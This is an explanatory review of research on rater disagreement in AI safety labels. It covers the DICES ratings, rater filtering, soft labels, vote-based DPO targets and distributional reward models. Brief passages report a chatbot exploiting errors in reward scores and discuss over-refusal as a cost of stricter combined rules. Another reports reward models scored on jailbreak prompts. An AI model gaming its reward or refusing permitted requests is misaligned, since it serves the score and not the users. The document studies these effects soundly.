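The regression weights cannot be negative, so a text counts as safe unless some concept counts against it. This keeps the models readable but makes some reasonable policies hard to express. For example, if a rater accepts a slur only in a history lesson, the regression cannot give the lesson a negative weight to offset the slur.

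The researchers first tested the method on labels from five language models. The regression predicted 73% to 82% of the labels on new texts about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, and 74% to 79% on WildGuard's dataset. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% holds for only three of the five models, and only on BeaverTails. On the labels published with the datasets, which the researchers describe as human, accuracy was 90% for BeaverTails and 76% for WildGuard. The "or" and "and" rules were about as accurate overall, but they identified only 62% of the texts labeled unsafe in WildGuard's data. The published labels give one answer per text, so they do not show how well the method predicts an individual person's judgments.

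In a controlled test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The fitted models recovered the difference, but the test was fairly easy because the two policies differed by a whole topic.

### What the inferred rules revealed in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then fitted rules to all 123 raters of DICES-350, including the 19 whom the dataset's creators had removed for poor work. They added concepts for what each side of the conversation was doing, such as the chatbot changing the subject, and compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels.

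Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user behaved harmfully, even if the chatbot replied safely. They seem to have judged the whole conversation when the task was to judge the last reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and some objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics. The researchers attribute both objections to an ambiguous policy, which did not make clear whether deflection was good enough. The expert label was "safe" in their example of each pattern.

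These diagnoses are less certain than they look because raters can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a user makes a hateful remark and the chatbot changes the subject. One rater answers "unsafe" because of the remark, and another because the chatbot let it pass. Their answers would differ only in conversations where the chatbot firmly objects to the hateful remark. The first rater would still answer "unsafe", but the second would answer "safe". The chatbot in DICES was often friendly and non-committal, so the dataset may contain few such conversations. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about but not why.

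The researchers also fitted rules to each rater group's majority label. The rules for Millennials, unlike those for older raters, flagged a conversation in which the user argued that the Earth is flat. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. College-educated raters objected to a reply about tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice, while raters with no more than a high-school education did not. The researchers read such cases as differences in priorities. Each case is a single conversation, so it is better treated as something to investigate further.

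For most groups, the inferred rules identified conversations that the group's majority called unsafe but the overall majority called safe, so the majority label would hide those objections. The rules identified fewer such conversations for women, White raters, Generation Z and the college-educated, which were the largest groups in their categories. This is partly because a large group supplies more of the votes that decide the majority. The researchers also seem to have counted matches in the same conversations they used to infer the rules, which would make the rules look more informative than they are.

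They suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that a system flags whatever any group considers harmful. Because the added rules can only make the system stricter, this would not help a group that finds the majority too cautious. It would probably also make chatbots decline more requests that they should answer, a problem called over-refusal.

### When a group uses the scale differently

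Scoring habits can make groups, as well as individuals, appear to hold different values. Suppose two groups rank five replies in the same order of harm, but one scores them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the developer counts 2 or more as unsafe, the first group appears to object to three replies and the second to two, even if the second group just avoids high numbers.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a group's scores rise with the severity of harm. Nobody can observe severity directly, so the paper uses a safe or unsafe label for each item as a reference. The label comes from either trained experts or all the other raters.

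One of their measures, monotonic precision area, is higher for a group if each step up the scale goes with a larger share of items that the reference calls unsafe. Suppose that, for scores of 0 to 4, the share is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in one group and 10%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90% in a second. The second group's scores of 1, 2 and 3 all carry the same information. The measure compares the share at each score with the highest share reached at lower scores, adds up the gains and divides by the largest possible total. The first group would get 0.67 and the second 0.53.

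The other measure, weighted recall area, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as failures. It shows whether a group separates safe from unsafe items at all, even if its middle scores are unreliable.

Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to ratings of AI-generated images and online comments, not chatbot replies. Latinx and East Asian raters scored lowest on monotonic precision when compared with expert ratings of images, but they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. Black raters scored lowest on both measures when compared with the rest of the crowd, but did not stand out in this way when compared with the experts, so the result depends on whose ratings define severity. A low score may mean that a group sees harms that the reference raters miss, and the researchers warn against using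 the measures to exclude groups.

Their simulations show that scoring habits alone can have similar effects. When simulated raters moved many of their scores down the scale, the separation between safe and unsafe items fell but monotonic precision barely changed. When they gave most items 0 and scattered higher scores randomly among the severe ones, monotonic precision fell but separation barely changed. Latinx and East Asian raters showed the second pattern for images. They may have disagreed with the experts about degrees of harm or used the middle of the scale loosely.

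### The case for cleaning labels first

Kraus and Kroll argue that even a subjective task contains noise, and that developers should reduce it before treating the remaining disagreement as informative. They recommend pilot studies, practice rounds, short sessions and clear instructions that do not try to define every concept. How much disagreement to keep depends on the task. If two people count the mentions of a name in a document and get different totals, at least one is wrong. But if they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, they are drawing on their own experiences and beliefs, and the developer should keep both answers.

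Kraus and Kroll tried this approach on a filter for a company's question-answering system. Two candidate classifiers barely agreed about 7,795 questions on controversial topics or values, with a kappa of 0.09. Kraus and Kroll recruited 86 people to judge 50 questions that only the stricter classifier had flagged, gave them a practice question and removed six who failed an attention check. Agreement among the other 80 was still low, with an alpha of 0.21, so inattention alone is unlikely to explain the split. For most questions, people leaned towards "yes" when asked whether the answer would be subjective or based on values, and the company's researchers favoured the stricter classifier. But someone can consider a question subjective and still want the system to answer it.

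Labeling errors can do real damage in training. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) added simulated errors to preference pairs for summaries and dialogue, and found that performance could be highly sensitive to the error rate. Filtering the data was the most effective remedy. However, a developer with real safety ratings doesn't know which labels are wrong, as researchers do when they simulate the errors.

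In the relabeling experiment in *Paved with True Intents*, 27.5% of prompts changed label, which seems to support cleaning the labels. About 15% of the prompts went from safe to harmful and 12% went the other way. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among prompts written to disguise their purpose (19%, against 7% for the others). The researchers suggest that such disguises fool automated labelers more often than people.

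But they had chosen difficult prompts, which a set of classifiers rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful, so the 27.5% is not an error rate for the whole dataset. The new raters were six university students, and most prompts received only one new rating. Where several students rated the same prompt, their agreement (kappa) was 0.55 after the scale was reduced to two labels. If the labels were roughly balanced, two students would have disagreed on about 22% of prompts. That is only slightly less than the 27.5% of labels that changed, so much of the change may come from asking a different person.

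Adding each student's one-sentence description of what the user wanted raised the classifier's F1 score from 0.811 to 0.822. The new labels alone had raised it by about the same amount. Developers can also use such descriptions to tell whether two raters disagreed about the harm or understood the request differently.

### When cleaning removes sincere views

Many developers clean data by removing raters who often disagree with others. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on the 123 raters of DICES-350 and on a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of whom had been flagged as spammers. The first filter scored raters by their average agreement (kappa) with the others. The second, CrowdTruth, also relies on agreement but allows for unclear items. The third, MACE, estimates how often each rater gives the true answer instead of spamming.

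On DICES, the kappa filter and MACE identified spammers more accurately than removing nobody only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. They did best at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody, and in the survey no filter ever did better than removing nobody. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters with these filters, because further removals pulled the average rating away from that of the genuine raters. Some of the 19 flagged DICES raters may have been sincere, because disagreement had counted against them.

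The filters fail partly because they were built on the assumption that spammers answer randomly. Most of the flagged raters looked like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. In DICES, someone who always clicked "safe" would match just over 60% of all judgments, while two ordinary raters agree on about 57% of conversations. Raw agreement would rank that person above many careful raters. Kappa avoids this mistake because it corrects for chance agreement.

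*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes judging raters against their own group instead of the whole crowd. Its statistical model assumes that each group has one true label for each item. A rater's reliability is the probability that they give their group's label; otherwise, they answer out of careless habit. The model estimates the groups' labels and the raters' reliability together.

They tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five ratings for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed more often, majority voting and four other methods increasingly lost the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The minority's labels were still harder to recover than the majority's, because about a third of items would have no minority rater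 among their five.

The simulation also favoured NUTMEG, because every simulated group had a single view of each item, as the model assumes. Real groups are less uniform. For example, Asian women in DICES-350 agreed with one another less than with other raters. NUTMEG could incorrectly classify a sincere dissenter within such a group as a careless rater.

### Checks that separate signal from noise

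The most direct test for passing mistakes is to have raters judge the same conversations again. Two DICES raters give different answers on about 43% of conversations. If, for example, each rater changed 18% of their own answers the second time, two people with identical views would differ on about 18% of conversations through slips alone, and most of the 43% would have a more stable cause.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on a task that doesn't involve safety. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, and explained their answers. Two months later they judged the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. For ambiguous pairs, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high as for other pairs, but the odds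 that people rejected their own label were about a third lower. Many answers that looked like errors were readings that the people who gave them still accepted. The ninefold figure is inflated, because the researchers used the labels to decide which pairs were ambiguous.

Stable answers can still be mistaken, since a rater who misreads the task once will usually misread it again. The table shows the likely results of four checks for different kinds of rater.

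| Rater | Repeats own answers | Passes attention checks | Agrees within a group | Held-out ratings are predictable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks at random | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Always clicks "safe" | Yes | Not if a check is clearly unsafe | Often, if "safe" is common | Yes |
| Judges the user, not the reply | Mostly | Depends on the check | With others who misread the task | Yes |
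| Reads a vague rule strictly | Mostly | Yes | With others who read it that way | Yes |
| Holds different values | Mostly | Yes | With others who share them | Yes |

Attention checks work best when they target a likely mistake. For example, a conversation in which the user is hateful and the model firmly refuses would catch raters who judge the user instead of the model. An instruction to click "yes" would catch only raters who aren't reading. The correct answer must be beyond dispute, or the check will remove raters for their opinions.

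Chew and colleagues warn that higher-than-chance agreement within a group does not prove that raters share a perspective, because they may use the same shortcut or have learned from the same training examples. Accurately predicting a person's held-out ratings shows only that the ratings follow a pattern, since the ratings of someone who always clicks "safe" can be predicted perfectly.

None of these checks separates a strict reading of a vague rule from a difference in values. To tell them apart, the developer has to change the rule and ask the raters again. If the new policy states that changing the subject counts as a safe response, raters who were only unsure what the rule meant should change their answers. Some others will follow the new rule while disagreeing with it, so the developer would need to ask each rater for two ratings, one under the policy and one giving their own opinion.

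## How can a model be trained on the spread of ratings?

Some disagreement remains after a developer has removed careless ratings and clarified the rules. The simplest way to train on this disagreement is to use each item's label distribution as the training target, called a soft label. The soft label for the religious joke is 40% unsafe and 60% safe. To build it, the developer needs to know how many people chose each answer, but not who they were.

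### The target that a soft label sets

Developers usually train a safety classifier to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. If the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability q and a share p of raters chose that answer, the loss on the soft label is:

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of the loss with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p. For the joke, the loss is 0.67 if the model predicts 40%, 0.98 if it predicts 10%, and 1.85 if it predicts 1%.

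Under the majority rule, the joke's label is "safe", so p becomes 0 and the loss simplifies to −log(1 − q). This loss falls as q approaches 0, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty that the joke is safe. For an item that most raters called unsafe, training pushes q towards 1.

A classifier also has to generalise across similar items, which weakens this effect when panels are small. Suppose 40% of people would object to every joke of this kind, and three randomly chosen raters judge each joke. Then 35% of the jokes get a majority for "unsafe", and a classifier that cannot tell the jokes apart does best by predicting a 35% chance of "unsafe" for each one. With panels of 25 raters, it would predict about 15%. Adding raters per item therefore makes soft labels more accurate but majority labels a worse guide to the spread of opinion.

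A developer can train toward the same target without calculating shares by treating each rating as a separate training example. The joke then appears four times labeled "unsafe" and six times labeled "safe", so its total loss is −4 log q − 6 log(1 − q). This is ten times the soft-label loss, so the best prediction is still 40%. But the joke now counts ten times as much as an item with one rating. To weight all items equally, the developer can divide each item's loss by its number of ratings.

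Another option is to draw one of an item's ratings at random on each pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that this has the same expected loss as training on the soft label, with extra randomness that is greatest for the most contested items. They tested it on photographs, each of which about 50 people had sorted into one of ten categories. Models trained on random single votes matched the full distribution as well as models trained on soft labels, with losses of 0.505 and 0.510, against 0.728 for majority labels. With only five votes per photo, single votes did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586), though the researchers repeated this comparison only five times.

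These methods can work even when each item has few ratings. With three raters, the soft label for the joke can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% unsafe, but errors in both directions cancel out over many similar items. This assumes the ratings are right on average, which *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) calls "wisdom of the crowd". If the developer recruited no believers, the average would be wrong, and more ratings from the same pool would not correct it.

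### Do soft labels work on real disagreements?

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared soft and majority labels on three datasets. They kept large pretrained models fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, repeating each comparison ten times. The table shows how far the predictions were from the raters' distribution, measured by KL divergence (0 is a perfect match).

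| Task | Ratings per item | Majority labels | Soft labels | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| Ambiguous photographs | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but that is the figure for photographs alone, and the three reductions average about 20%. Soft labels also made the models more uncertain about the items that raters disagreed on. On the sentence task, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on that task but did not change significantly on the other two.

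Part of this benefit might come from making the model less confident about everything, which a developer can do with majority labels alone. In label smoothing, the developer takes a small amount of probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the labels, using the same amount for every item. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared this with soft labels on the same sentence task, this time adjusting the whole language model. The best smoothing reduced the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, and soft labels reduced it to 0.136. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.49 with majority labels, and no amount of smoothing raised it. With soft labels, it was 0.64.

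Kohli also found that ten ratings per item were enough for about 90% of the improvement in KL divergence, but the model needed 20 to 50 for a comparable improvement in identifying contested items. The usual three to five ratings are therefore better for estimating the overall level of disagreement than for finding which replies raters disagree about. The exact numbers come from one task, although the two measures also levelled off at different points in an exploratory check on the DICES safety ratings.

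Singh and colleagues recommend collecting several ratings per item by default for contested tasks, including safety. Their experiments support this for classifiers, but they did not test safety ratings or train a chatbot.

### Soft labels for preference pairs

For a preference pair, the soft label is the share of raters who prefer reply A to reply B. DPO compares the chatbot with a frozen copy of its starting version. In the notation of *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), slightly simplified, the scaled margin between the replies is:

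m = β [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

Here π(A) is the probability that the chatbot writes reply A, and π₀(A) is the probability that the frozen copy does. The margin is 0 before training and grows as the chatbot shifts from B towards A. The developer chooses β, and with a smaller β the chatbot has to shift further to reach the same margin.

DPO converts the margin into a predicted probability that a rater prefers A, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). The ordinary loss for a pair in which A won is −log σ(m). If a share p of raters preferred A, the loss on the soft label is:

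loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(m))

This is the classifier's loss with σ(m) in place of q, so it is lowest when σ(m) = p. Solving for the margin gives m = log(p / (1 − p)). The best margin is 0 for an even split, about 0.41 when 60% prefer A, and about 2.20 when 90% do.

With a hard label, p is 1 and no finite margin is best, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The ordinary method therefore pushes just as hard on a pair that raters split 6 to 4 as on one where they all agreed. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives this as one reason DPO often becomes unstable over several passes through the data and has to be stopped early. A developer with only one rating per pair can replace the 1 with a slightly smaller number, as *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests. A value of 0.9 makes the best margin 2.20 for every pair, regardless of how much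 raters would disagree about it.

With ordinary settings, training on a 60/40 split nearly eliminates the reply that the minority of raters prefer. If a share p of raters prefer reply A to reply B, training to the best margin multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β. A common value of β is 0.1, so a 60/40 split multiplies the ratio by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the chatbot began equally likely to write either reply, it would now choose A over B 98% of the time. It would match the raters' 60/40 split only with β = 1. Soft labels still limit how far a contested pair moves the chatbot, since a 90/10 split would multiply the ratio by about 3.5 billion.

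### Counting votes as evidence

A raw share of votes does not show how many people voted. Three votes to two and 30 to 20 are both 60%, but the smaller vote is much weaker evidence that most people prefer A. Cho and colleagues allow for this in Vote-based Preference Optimization (VPO), which replaces the raw share with a Bayesian estimate:

p̂ = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the two replies. The formula is based on the assumption that, before any votes come in, the true share is equally likely to favour either reply. In effect, it adds c imaginary votes to each side. Cho and colleagues set c to 1. The table shows the resulting DPO targets.

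| Votes | Raw share | Best margin | VPO estimate | Best margin with VPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 30 to 20 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 31/52 = 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 3 to 0 | 1.00 | None | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 30 to 0 | 1.00 | None | 31/32 = 0.97 | 3.43 |

The estimate also gives unanimous pairs a finite margin, which can be too small when the panel is small. If three raters all prefer a refusal over instructions for making a weapon, the target implies that a fifth of people would prefer the instructions. A developer could reduce c for such items, but three ratings are too few to determine the right value.

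Cho and colleagues tested the method on comments from Reddit, a discussion site, using each comment's score as its number of votes. For example, four comments on reducing the sugar in recipes scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. Ordinary DPO treats 15 against 14 the same as 101 against 9, but VPO sets a target of 0.52 for the first pair and 0.91 for the second. However, a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one, and someone may have voted on one comment without reading the other, so the scores are not votes between two replies.

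GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, compared each trained chatbot's replies with those of the same chatbot before preference training. The table shows how often it preferred the trained version's replies on general prompts from outside Reddit.

| Training method | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| DPO with the same target of 0.7 for every pair | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| DPO with VPO targets | 57.1% | 55.4% |

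For the smaller model, the gain over DPO is within the margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. For the larger one it is 23 points, but DPO had made that model much worse than its starting version. Giving every pair the same softer target recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the finite margin mattered more than the vote counts. A test with Identity Preference Optimization, a related method that already sets a finite margin, also suggests this. When Cho and colleagues added vote counts to it, LLaMA's win rate on the general prompts barely changed, from 51.9% to 51.7%, though the win rate corrected for reply length rose from 48.5% to 49.7%.

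In a second dataset, the "votes" came from GPT-4's scores for each reply, so that experiment did not involve human disagreement. Neither dataset contained safety ratings.

The strength of each rater's preference does little to make up for having few votes, according to a test in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). When some raters strongly preferred a reply, another rater was only 3.65 percentage points more likely to agree with them than when their preference was weak.

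### Ordinary preference learning as a voting rule

An ordinary reward model, like DPO, fits a single pair best when the gap between the two scores is log(p / (1 − p)). But it gives each reply only one score, which has to account for comparisons with many other replies. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the scores represent when raters differ in ways that aren't in the model's input.

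They proved that such a model ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. When the loss is at its lowest, a reply's average predicted share of wins equals its Borda count. The predicted share rises with the reply's score, so a reply with a higher Borda count gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each reply any score.

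Suppose the chatbot could write the original joke about religion, write a milder one, or refuse. Six raters prefer the original joke, then the milder one, then a refusal. The four objectors prefer the milder joke, then a refusal, then the original.

| Reply | Share who prefer it to each alternative | Borda count | Majority contests won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original joke | 60% over milder joke, 60% over refusal | 0.6 | 2 |
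| Milder joke | 40% over original, 100% over refusal | 0.7 | 1 |
| Refusal | 40% over original, 0% over milder joke | 0.2 | 0 |

A reward model trained on all the ratings would score the milder joke highest. If the developer first reduced each pair's ratings to a majority label, the original joke would score highest instead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies this second procedure as the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win. The choice between soft and majority labels can therefore change both which reply the chatbot learns to prefer and how strongly it prefers it.

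The Borda count has its own weaknesses. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-copies of a reply can change the result. If the candidates also included three slightly reworded versions of the original joke, and raters had no preference among the versions, the original would beat the milder joke by 0.54 to 0.52. Raters can also gain by misreporting their views. If the six who liked the original joke pretended to prefer a refusal to the milder joke, the original would come first.

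The rule also ignores how much a reply matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot that advises college applicants learns from mostly high-income users. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This slightly helps most users but badly hurts those who need the money. The researchers proved that no method using only such comparisons can always find the reply with the highest average benefit.

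### Reward models that output a distribution

A single score also doesn't show why a vote was close. If raters split evenly between two replies, they may see little difference between them, or half may strongly prefer each one. An ordinary reward model gives the two replies the same score in both cases. One remedy is to include the rater's identity with each rating, as *RE-PO* (2025) does to estimate each rater's reliability. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a range of scores for each reply instead.

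In one version, the model outputs a mean score μ and a spread σ for each reply. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training raises the probability of the choices that raters made, which the model can do by changing the means or the spreads. The other version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two separate camps of raters.

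The researchers tested both on a dataset in which half of the comparisons favoured the more helpful reply and half the less harmful one. They gave the models no information about which instruction applied to each comparison. They then ran the models on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often a model scored the harmful reply above the safe one.

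| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, trained only on helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, trained only on harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by low score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
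| Categorical, ranked by low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When the models ranked replies by their mean scores, both did worse than the ordinary model. The improvement came from ranking each reply by its 1st percentile, the score below which the model predicts only 1% of judgments will fall. Suppose a harmful reply has a mean of 2 and a spread of 2, while a safe one has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5. The harmful reply ranks higher by mean, but the safe reply ranks higher by 1st percentile, at about −0.2 against −2.7.

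This experiment is good evidence that an average can hide a conflict over safety. But the conflict came from two different instructions, not from raters with different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the reward models without using them to train a chatbot. Ranking by the lowest plausible score would also penalize harmless replies that divide people, such as a fair answer about abortion.

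### Can reward models recognise contested pairs?

A year later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied reward models on real disagreements between raters. Raters were divided on 39% of the pairs of responses in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets with three to five ratings per pair. Much of the disagreement was about length, format or an unclear request. Among the MultiPref disagreements that the researchers read, about 5% involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 20% a choice between two refusals.

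Reward models strongly favoured one reply even when raters were divided. One model was trained to predict combined ratings on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on which was better, 1.34 when each reply had raters who strongly preferred it, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

Training an ordinary reward model for MultiPref on every rating made it less confident in general. Its average predicted preference fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. But the model still could not recognise new pairs that would divide people. It scored 0.44 on a measure of this where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The formula log(p / (1 − p)) gives the best gap for a pair whose votes are known, but for a new pair the model has to judge from the text alone whether people will disagree.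 A few votes per training pair may be too few to learn this from.

Models that predicted a distribution did somewhat better. On HelpSteer2, the original mean-and-spread method scored 0.57, while a model that predicted how many raters would give each of the five scores reached 0.65. Zhang and colleagues also raised the mean-and-spread method's score on MultiPref from 0.55 to 0.62 by training it on ties and on strong and slight preferences. These distinctions help because indifferent raters tend to call a pair a tie, while divided raters express strong preferences in opposite directions.

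Later researchers have tried to learn the spread more reliably. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that preference pairs alone cannot determine the scale, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Such doubling wouldn't change which reply has the higher 1st percentile either. A more practical problem is that the learned spread in their tests was strongly correlated with the mean, so it added little information. They corrected this by also training on rough quality grades from other AI models.

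They directly compared soft and majority labels for ordinary reward models. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, majority labels did better after training on MultiPref (75.9% against 71.7%), and soft labels did better after training on the newer HelpSteer3 (79.4% against 77.7%). They then used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small chatbot. With majority labels, the quality of the chatbot's replies soon fell as it learned to exploit errors in the scores. They report no such rapid fall with soft labels. This favours soft labels, but another single-score reward model judged the replies, so the test doesn't measure how well the chatbot served people who disagreed.

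Other recent models, including the one in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), can represent several separate groups of scores. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a model that gradually turns random noise into a score, and they draw 32 scores for each reply. The scores fell into separate groups for 63% of the replies that people had given both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the replies on which raters nearly agreed, which is a high rate of false alarms. When Wang and colleagues penalised replies with widely spread scores, the reward model chose the better reply only slightly more often, with accuracy rising from 62.5% to 62.8% on a harmlessness test with three candidates.

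### Someone still has to choose a threshold

If a classifier correctly predicts that 35% of raters would object to a reply, a 50% threshold allows the reply and a 30% threshold blocks it. Suppose a share p of people would object, showing the reply does harm h to each of them, and blocking it does harm b to each of the others. Blocking is better when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × b, so the threshold should be b / (b + h). A threshold of 50% is right if h and b are equal, 30% if h is about 2.3 times b, and 10% if h is nine times b. Safety ratings do not measure h or b. The right ratio also depends on the type of reply, since wrongly allowing instructions for a weapon does far more damage than wrongly allowing a crude joke.

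Taking the majority label also means choosing a threshold, 50%, before training begins. With soft labels, a developer can change the threshold later, or use different ones for different harms, without retraining the classifier. The choice is harder to see in methods that train the chatbot directly. In DPO, the value of β determines how much more likely the chatbot becomes to give a reply that 60% of raters prefer. Ranking replies by the 1st percentile in the jailbreak experiment was a similar choice, and the ratings did not determine that number.

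The choice of threshold can also affect how a chatbot performs on public tests, many of which use another language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which raters disagreed and one reply complied while the other refused. The judge chose the complying reply 68% of the time, the refusal 18%, and a tie in the rest. They also found 21 such disputes among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, and its judge chose the complying reply in all of them. A chatbot trained with a 30% threshold would therefore probably score worse on these prompts than one trained with a 50% threshold, even if both developers had predicted the raters' views perfectly.

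## How can training give weight to particular people or groups?

Soft labels don't record who objected to a reply. If the objectors share a trait or an experience, a developer may want to count their views more heavily in training or give people like them a different reply. To do either, the developer needs to know something about the raters, the users, or both.

Suppose users ask a chatbot how to fast for several days. It can give a full answer with exact schedules and calorie limits, or a careful one with general advice and a clear explanation of the risks. For 70% of users, the full answer is worth 1.0 and the careful one 0.7. The other 30% have had an eating disorder, and for them the full answer is worth 0 and the careful one 0.6.

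| Rule | Reply | Worth to the 70% | Worth to the 30% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority preference | Full | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Highest average | Full | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Careful | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Each group gets the reply it prefers | Full or careful | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

Training on soft labels would also favour the full answer. But the careful answer's average is only 0.03 lower, and it would be higher if the developer gave the smaller group slightly more than a third of the total weight instead of 30%. The table also assumes that 0.6 means the same for both groups, which neither safety ratings nor preference pairs can establish.

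### One output for each rater

A developer who wants to change how much each rater counts after training needs a model that predicts each rater's judgments separately. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a classifier with one output per rater. A shared language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small layer for each rater uses those numbers to predict that rater's label. Training adds up the errors for the raters who labeled the text. Every label helps train the shared model, so the predictions for each rater also benefit from texts that rater never saw.

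They tested the classifier on 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network. Eighteen raters had judged whether the posts contained hate speech, with about three ratings per post. A vote among the classifier's 18 predicted labels matched the real majority label with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. Training took about 22 minutes, one minute longer than for the ordinary classifier. Separate models for each rater took 158 minutes to train and scored only 53.5, because some raters had labeled too few posts.

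The higher F1 score came from fewer false alarms. Of the posts that the new classifier flagged, 59% were hateful by majority label, compared with 50% for the ordinary one. But it found only 60% of the hateful posts, while the ordinary classifier found 69%. A developer who worries most about missed harms would need to flag posts even when fewer than half of the predicted votes are "hateful".

The method did less well on a dataset of emotion labels from 82 raters, where it scored below the ordinary classifier for four of six emotions. Six raters had labeled fewer than 100 training texts each, and the emotions were rare, so some outputs had no positive training examples. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, the method scored higher than the classifier on four emotions, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

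On the Gab posts, the spread of the predicted labels matched real disagreement better than the ordinary classifier's confidence did, but a model trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well as the spread. Separate outputs are therefore most useful to a developer who wants to know who disagrees or to change whose views count.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) deals with sparse data by grouping raters who tend to agree and training one output per group. It reports that this gives better results than using majority labels or one output per rater, and takes less computation than modeling every rater. The method doesn't require demographic information, but people who misread the task in the same way could also end up in their own group.

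### Choosing a simulated jury

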